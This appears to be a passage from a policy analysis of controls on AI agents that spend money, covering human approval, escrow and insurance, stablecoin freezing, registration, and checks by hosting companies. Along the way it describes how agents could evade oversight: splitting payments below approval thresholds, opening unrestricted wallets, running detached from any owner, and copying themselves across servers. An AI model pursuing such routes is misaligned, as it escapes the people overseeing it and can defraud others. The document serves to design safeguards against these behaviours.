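Human approval lets a person catch problems that no fixed rule covers. The main objection to it is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both identify this as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately, for example by flooding a reviewer with requests.

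*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a principal to approve more payments can make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent makes 300 payments a day, one of which is bad. A principal who has to approve all 300 might catch the bad one 30% of the time. If the wallet requests approval for only five, the principal might look carefully and catch the bad one 90% of the time, provided it is among the five. With these invented numbers, requesting fewer approvals is better if the five include the bad payment more than a third of the time. The paper bases its argument on a mathematical model of fatigue, not an experiment on people.

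*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence about real users from 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the agent was about to do. Fatigue may explain many of the 80, but preventing the 31 would require requests that explain the agent's action better.

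*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven, and an AI reviewer let through about 46%. People who set rules in advance let through the most, about 60%, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked.

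Fatigue is a poor explanation for this result. Eighteen requests aren't many, and the people who set rules let more through even though they saw fewer requests, about 11 on average. Perhaps they didn't recognise the extra actions as a problem, or cared less because the money and files weren't theirs. Either way, showing people fewer requests may not be enough to make them good reviewers.

A request may also leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can look harmless by itself but complete a harmful sequence. A $15 gift card is an ordinary purchase, but the twentieth in an hour probably isn't, and a reviewer who sees only the latest request can't tell the difference. An agent could also split a $200 purchase into ten payments of $20 to stay below an approval threshold. A daily cap catches this without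 relying on anyone's attention, so human approval works better as a supplement to fixed limits than as a replacement.

### Escrow and underwriting

Spending limits reduce losses but don't compensate anyone. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the request, makes a risky bet with borrowed money and loses everything. It is unclear whether anyone would have to pay the customer back.

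*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules for such cases, called the Agentic Risk Standard. If a customer risks only the agent's fee, as when the agent writes a report, a third party or smart contract holds the fee in escrow and pays the agent's provider only if the work meets the agreed conditions.

Escrow isn't enough for the currency exchange, because the agent needs the $10,000 before anyone can judge its work. The standard therefore adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and promises to repay the customer if the agent fails in an agreed way. The underwriter can require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if the agent fails.

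Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent loses the whole $10,000, and the provider puts up $2,000. The underwriter would pay the other $8,000, so it needs a premium of $80 to break even on average. If the agent charges $20 for the exchange, insurance costs four times as much as the service. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the premium could fall to about $8.

Nobody yet knows the real failure rates well enough to set such prices. Hua and colleagues tested their standard only in a simulation, and Lichtenberg reports that they regard accurate pricing as the main obstacle. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that the risks of the most advanced agents are largely unpriced. Somebody must also decide whether the agent failed, which is easier when it exchanges currency than when it makes an investment that may have lost money through bad luck.

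Shared faults are a problem for insurers too. An underwriter that charges $100 to insure each of 10,000 exchanges collects $1 million. If the agents fail independently, it should expect about 100 claims totaling $800,000. If one fault makes every agent fail, it owes $80 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that society-wide disasters, including loss of control over AI systems, would need special arrangements such as government support or an insurance fund shared by AI developers. An ordinary underwriter could still make agents safer by refusing to insure any without spending limits.

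### Agents released without limits

A limit on a wallet applies only to the money in that wallet. An agent with a strict allowance can create a new blockchain address and ask its customers to pay there. The smart contract that controls its first wallet does not restrict the second. Preventing this would require controlling the agent's computer and its dealings with customers, as well as its allowance.

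Wallet limits restrain an agent only if the person who deploys it chooses to set them. A company that wants to protect its own money has good reason to cap the agent's spending, keep a master key and use permissions that expire. Someone who releases an agent to commit fraud, or to keep running regardless of what anyone else wants, has no such reason. Merchants that use AP2 can turn away an agent without a mandate, but the agent can still buy from sellers that don't ask for one.

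## Controls at issuers, exchanges, compute providers and regulators

An agent released without spending limits still has to deal with companies its deployer doesn't control. One issues its stablecoins, another exchanges them for bank money, and a third rents it a server. In September 2025, Denton suggested using the financial companies in this chain to govern AI agents, in a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. The post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, argues that payments are a good control point because authorities can count them and because most pass through a few large companies that can see and refuse them.

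Denton proposes a financial system with two tiers. People would keep the freedom they now have over their money, while agents would get a more restricted kind of access. The possible rules include:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- closer management of the interfaces through which agents' software connects to payment services
- limits on what these wallets may buy, or on the number and value of their payments
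- a system that flags unusual payments by agents and passes them on for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to refuse service to agents in high-risk situations

Denton calls giving AI agents revocable access to money "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling means making a finished AI model more capable without much extra computing power, for example by giving it a web browser. Money has a similar effect, because an agent can use it to hire people or buy services. A government could let agents use money, watch what they do with it, and then withdraw access if the results were bad or relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated.

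Withdrawing access stops an agent's future payments but doesn't undo past ones, so an agent that has paid for a server a year in advance can keep using it. Once businesses depend on agents, withdrawing access from all of them could also become harder than withdrawing it from one. If a town's bakeries, mills and haulage companies all ordered supplies through agents, cutting off every agent at once would stop bread deliveries too.

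Denton also claims that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. This may be too strong, since ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors it already had, and a persuasive agent might get people to spend their own money. The claim is more convincing for an agent that has to rent its own server.

### Three agents

How well these controls work depends heavily on who deployed the agent. Three invented cases cover most of the range:

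- A travel company's agent books hotels for customers. The company keeps records and wants to obey the law.
- A hobbyist rents a small server, gives an agent $200 in USDC and the only private key, tells it to make money, and stops paying attention.
- Someone who wants to stay anonymous releases an agent with its own key and tells it to keep itself running. Qu and colleagues call this mode of operation "launch-and-detach".

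Under Denton's proposal, the travel company would register its agent's wallet, but the hobbyist might never hear of the register and the anonymous deployer would ignore it. The register would therefore at first list the agents that least need registering. It would become more useful if sellers and payment companies refused unregistered agents, but they would first need a way to distinguish agents' payments from people's.

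### Users and exchangers in US law

Existing US rules mostly apply to companies that handle other people's money. FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, distinguished three roles in its guidance on virtual currencies. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger runs a business that exchanges it for other money, and an administrator runs a business that issues and redeems it. Unlike users, exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, so they must register, keep records and report to the government.

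The hobbyist's agent seems to count as a user under the guidance when it buys market data from its own wallet, though the user is probably the hobbyist, because the guidance applies to persons and software isn't one. Either way, nobody would have to register the wallet or report the purchase under these rules, although laws against fraud would still apply. If the agent started a payment business, accepting bitcoin from one customer and passing it to another, whoever ran the agent might be a money transmitter.

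Allen and colleagues cite the 2013 distinction as a partial success for the cryptocurrency movement, which wanted to let people pay without intermediaries. The distinction was also practical, because regulators could supervise a few hundred exchanges much more easily than millions of shoppers, and most shoppers had to use an exchange to get their coins. An agent that earns digital money and spends it with sellers who accept it may never need an exchange.

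In December 2020, FinCEN tried to extend its view of self-custody by proposing that banks and money businesses file reports and verify customers' identities in transactions involving wallets that people held themselves, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. The law firm reported the proposal's withdrawal in August 2024. Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, reports that FinCEN formally dropped it in October 2026 and also abandoned a rule on mixers. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the withdrawal of another proposal, which would have required companies to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, including those in cryptocurrency.

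### The duty to be able to freeze

The US government has dropped these plans for self-custody but is placing more duties on stablecoin issuers. The GENIUS Act, passed in 2025, treats licensed issuers as financial institutions under the money-laundering laws. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed by FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, sets out what this involves. An issuer must be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. It may issue a stablecoin only if it can and will obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer.

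A stablecoin's issuer can freeze tokens because the coin's smart contract records how much each address holds. If the issuer blocks an address in the contract, whoever has the private key can still sign payments, but the tokens won't move. Some issuers can also destroy the tokens at one address and issue the same amount to another, which they sometimes do to return money to victims of crime. The sums can be large, as in June 2025, when US prosecutors asked a court for more than $225 million in stablecoins that they linked to investment fraud.

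However, the issuer usually doesn't know who holds its tokens. Most issuers deal directly with a few large companies, such as exchanges, which pass the tokens on to everyone else. The proposed rule calls these direct dealings the primary market and everything else the secondary market. Its example of a secondary-market payment is one from a self-held wallet to a shop, which is the kind the hobbyist's agent makes.

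Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers' duties to check their customers would generally stop at the primary market, while their ability to block transactions would have to cover the secondary market too. In June 2026, regulators proposed a separate rule on identity checks that takes the same approach. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the regulators provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check every holder as unfeasible. An issuer could therefore freeze the hobbyist's $200 without any duty to know whose money it was, though someone else would have to identify the address first.

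Much of this was not yet binding in December 2026. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, completed its rules on reserves, redemption and custody in October 2026 but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. The Treasury's proposal on those subjects was open for comment until June 2026. It would apply 12 months after the final version, so it can't bind issuers before mid-2027. Until then, freezing depends mainly on existing sanctions law, court orders and issuers' own policies.

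### European rules and the Financial Action Task Force

In the European Union, the rules that apply to an agent's money are spread over several laws, and Wu names three that each address part of the problem. MiCA, the EU's main law on cryptocurrency, has been in operation since late 2024. DORA is meant to keep financial companies running when their technology suppliers fail. In late 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including some cloud companies. The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers of AI systems.

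None of the three regulations was written for an agent that pays its own costs. DORA might make a cloud company more reliable, but it doesn't provide a way to check who rents the servers. The AI Act's division of duties works for the travel company because regulators can find the company. Wu considers the case of an anonymous developer's agent on decentralised infrastructure unresolved. A further EU regulation does deal directly with self-custody. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a self-held wallet, the exchange must assess whether the customer controls that wallet. This could link the hobbyist to a wallet, but the agent's one-cent purchases from the wallet never pass through the exchange.

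The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes payments between self-held wallets as a key vulnerability, because no company with a duty to check them takes part. The report says criminals have used stablecoins to buy prohibited goods without first converting the coins into bank money, although there is little data on how often this happens.

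The finding weakens Denton's expectation that the points where people convert digital money into bank money will remain useful controls even if agents use cryptocurrency. Those points are useful only while agents need bank money to buy things. FATF wants countries to monitor whether stablecoins become usable for ordinary purchases without conversion. Agents can already buy data through x402 without converting, although the sums are small. The report also describes countries that require issuers to build freezing and lists of blocked addresses into their smart contracts. These controls would cover purchases that don't go through an exchange, so they suit agents better than checks at exchanges do.

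### Finding the person behind an agent

A victim who wants to stop an agent usually needs to know who runs it. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, points out that workers have to show identification and companies have to register an address and the name of someone who can be sued, but an AI agent can start trading without either. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, proposes three requirements:

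- Agents that make transactions on their own must have a registered identity.
- Anyone who deals with an agent must check its registration.
- A named person or company must be legally responsible for the agent, and the other side of each transaction must be told who that is.

The second requirement makes the agent's trading partners do some of the checking, much as banks must check that a company is registered before opening an account for it. An anonymous deployer still wouldn't register, but law-abiding sellers would have a reason to turn the deployer's agent away.

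Agents that can copy themselves are harder to register, because lawmakers have to decide whether an agent and its 50 copies count as one agent or 51. Hadfield thinks lawmakers can settle this by drawing an artificial boundary, as they do when they require every company to have a unique name. For payments, it might be simpler to register each wallet together with the person responsible for it. Copies that shared a wallet would then need one registration, and a copy with a new wallet would need another.

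Registration also needs technical systems to check it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025), which Denton cites, describes shared systems that would operate outside the agents. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company, and others would certify facts about its behavior or help people reverse its mistakes. The paper compares these systems to those on the web, where shopping became practical once browsers could check that a site was genuine.

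A company called Proof has built one such link. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Proof's protocol, x401, lets a website ask an agent for evidence of who it represents. Proof checks that person against a government identity document and a biometric signature. This shows that a real person stands behind the agent, but not that the person is paying attention. The hobbyist could pass the check and then forget about the agent for months. The check would still help, because the people the agent bothered could find out whom to contact.

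Without such evidence, some large companies refuse agents. According to Daodu, JPMorgan has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods and that users approved every transaction. Both could be right, because Amazon can't see Muse's safeguards or check that a user approved a purchase.

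A site can block only the agents it recognises, so a general ban would mainly affect agents that identify themselves, such as the travel company's. If sites admitted agents that could prove who was responsible for them, deployers would have a reason to disclose their use of agents.

### Somewhere to run

However much money an agent has, it needs a computer to run on, and Qu and colleagues note that the agent may depend on an account that requires identification. A hosting company can ask who its customers are, investigate complaints and suspend accounts. Suspension works just as well on an agent that holds bitcoin. Identity checks were also an obstacle for the models in the RepliBench tests.

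Governments already treat computing power as a control point for training large models. Denton explains that computing power is easy to detect and measure, that suppliers can deny it to a customer, and that few companies make the necessary chips. These advantages are weaker for regulating an agent that is already trained. The hobbyist's program needs only a small server and looks much like an ordinary website from outside.

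Access to the AI model is a better point for a check than the rental of a small server. The owner of a private model receives every request the agent makes, and fewer companies rent out the advanced processors that a large open-weight model needs than rent out small servers. Providers might sensibly require little from customers who rent a small server and much more from those who want hundreds of advanced processors.

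In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models with dangerous uses. Neither requirement would have applied to an American hobbyist. A foreign customer running a small agent would have faced the identity check but probably would not have been reported, because they would not be training a large model.

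Decentralised computing networks might be harder to supervise, but they are smaller than they report. Wu found that the network io.net listed 327,000 registered devices, a total inflated by fake registrations, while only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. A system of government checks that included the large hosting companies would therefore probably cover most of the computing supply.

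Checks can be useful even if they miss some attempts. In the earlier example of a self-copying agent, each copy made 0.3 new copies a day and people removed 0.2 a day for each existing copy, so ten copies would grow to about 200 in a month. If checks at hosting companies stopped half of the attempts to start a new copy, each copy would make only 0.15 new ones a day, which is below the removal rate. Ten copies would then shrink to about two in a month, on average, and eventually die out. If the checks stopped only a quarter of the attempts, ten copies would grow to about 21 in a month.

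In this example, the checks have to stop more than a third of attempts. Denton argues more generally that enforcement needn't be perfect if it creates enough friction. But the calculation assumes that the agent doesn't get better at passing the checks, and the threshold would be higher if people removed copies more slowly.

### How each control affects the three agents

| Control | Travel company's agent | Hobbyist's agent | Agent released to persist |
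|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration | The company complies | Works if the host or wallet software tells the hobbyist to register | The deployer doesn't comply, but some sellers refuse the agent |
| Identity checks at exchanges | The company passes | Show who bought the agent's first USDC | Help only if the money passes through an exchange that checks |
| Freezing by the issuer | Useful if someone steals the money | Stops the spending once someone reports the address | Stops payments in stablecoins but not in bitcoin |
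| Blocking by large sites | May shut out a legitimate agent | Keeps the agent away from those sites | Reduces the number of places where it can trade |
| Checks by hosts and model suppliers | The company passes | Show whom to contact | Slow down copying and allow the host to stop each copy it finds |

These controls may do the most good in the hobbyist's case. Suppose the agent starts sending invoices to strangers, and one of them complains to the hosting company. The hobbyist isn't hiding and doesn't want to defraud anyone, so a single phone call could end the problem that afternoon. The company would need only working contact details for the hobbyist and someone who reads complaints.

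These controls give the travel company little protection and mostly add compliance costs, since it already has reasons to supervise its agent and a court can hold it responsible. No control in the table is enough by itself against the agent released to persist. An issuer's freeze may leave that agent unable to pay for its next server, and a host's checks may leave it unable to use the bitcoin it still has. Together they would leave it fewer options than either would alone, if somebody has noticed the agent.

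### The cost to lawful users

Registering wallets would reduce privacy more than registering bank accounts does, because banks keep their customers' payments confidential while anyone can read a public blockchain. If the register leaked, strangers could look up a person's address and see every payment ever made from it. Michael Mosier, a former acting director of FinCEN, welcomed the end of the 2020 proposal on self-custody partly for this kind of reason, telling CoinDesk (2024) that such rules resembled putting "everyone's home address in a public phone book". A register that only investigators with a court order could search would reduce this danger, though it could still leak.

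The Digital Chamber, an industry group, objected that the proposal would have required wallet holders to report on the people they traded with, which is usually impossible on a blockchain. According to Troutman Pepper, though, the duty would have fallen on banks and money businesses. The objection is stronger against rules that apply to every wallet, because a market trader who accepts a stablecoin for a coffee can't be expected to investigate the customer. The regulators who rejected a "global" duty for issuers seem to have had a similar worry.

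Monitoring would also catch many innocent people. *FATF targets stablecoin wallets* (Poddar, 2026) reports that stablecoins accounted for 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by volume, but that illicit activity made up less than 1% of all cryptocurrency volume. Suppose 1% of a million wallets are used for crime. A system that flags 90% of those and only 1% of the rest would flag 9,000 criminal wallets and 9,900 innocent ones, so more than half of the flagged wallets would be innocent. An automatic freeze would be harsh on such weak evidence. A brief hold followed by a question to the owner would do less damage, although an agent's owner might take a while to answer.

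The rules could also favour large companies. If registration and monitoring cost a business $20,000 a year, a company whose agents make ten million payments would pay a fifth of a cent per payment. A start-up whose agents make 100,000 payments would pay 20 cents per payment, which is twenty times the price of a one-cent data request. Large sites may also have commercial reasons to keep out other companies' agents. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so acting on its concerns about Muse can help it against a competitor even if those concerns are sincere. A common standard for proving who is responsible for an agent would make such refusals easier to judge, because a site that turned away a properly identified agent would have to give a reason other than uncertainty about who is responsible.

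The power to cut off an agent could be misused, for example by a government against an agent that collected donations for its opponents. Denton leaves open who should hold the powers and suggests a central bank, consumer regulators, industry bodies or a new authority. An agent's owner would need a quick way to appeal, whoever holds them, because a mistaken freeze could stop a small business from paying its suppliers. Self-custody attracts some lawful users because it protects them from such mistakes.

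### Countries that don't take part

Controls of this kind work unevenly across borders. CMS's *FATF* (2026), a law firm's summary of the stablecoin report, notes that only a limited number of countries have rules specifically for stablecoin businesses. FATF's standards don't require rules for these businesses beyond those that already apply to exchanges and similar companies. 21 Analytics (2026) reports that, according to FATF's July 2026 update, many countries still have trouble turning legislation into effective supervision and enforcement.

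An exchange or hosting company in a country without checks can serve customers that others refuse, but a stablecoin issuer's smart contract applies the same rules to every holder. If a US court orders an issuer to freeze an address, the tokens at that address stop moving even if the agent, its server and its deployer are all abroad. According to FinCEN and OFAC, more than 99% of stablecoin value was tied to the dollar in July 2025, although not all issuers of dollar stablecoins are American.

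The GENIUS Act gives foreign stablecoin issuers a reason to cooperate, because exchanges and similar businesses will not be allowed to sell their stablecoins to people in the United States unless the issuers meet certain conditions. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would extend liability under the Act to exchanges, but *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the rules raise new compliance questions about stablecoins issued abroad.

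Governments have less influence over foreign hosting companies, most of which can do business without access to the US financial market. A country that wants an agent's server shut down may have to ask the government of the country where the server is located, and the agent could move before that government responds. An agreement that hosting companies will act quickly on each other's reports might therefore be more useful against agents that copy themselves than another rule about payments.
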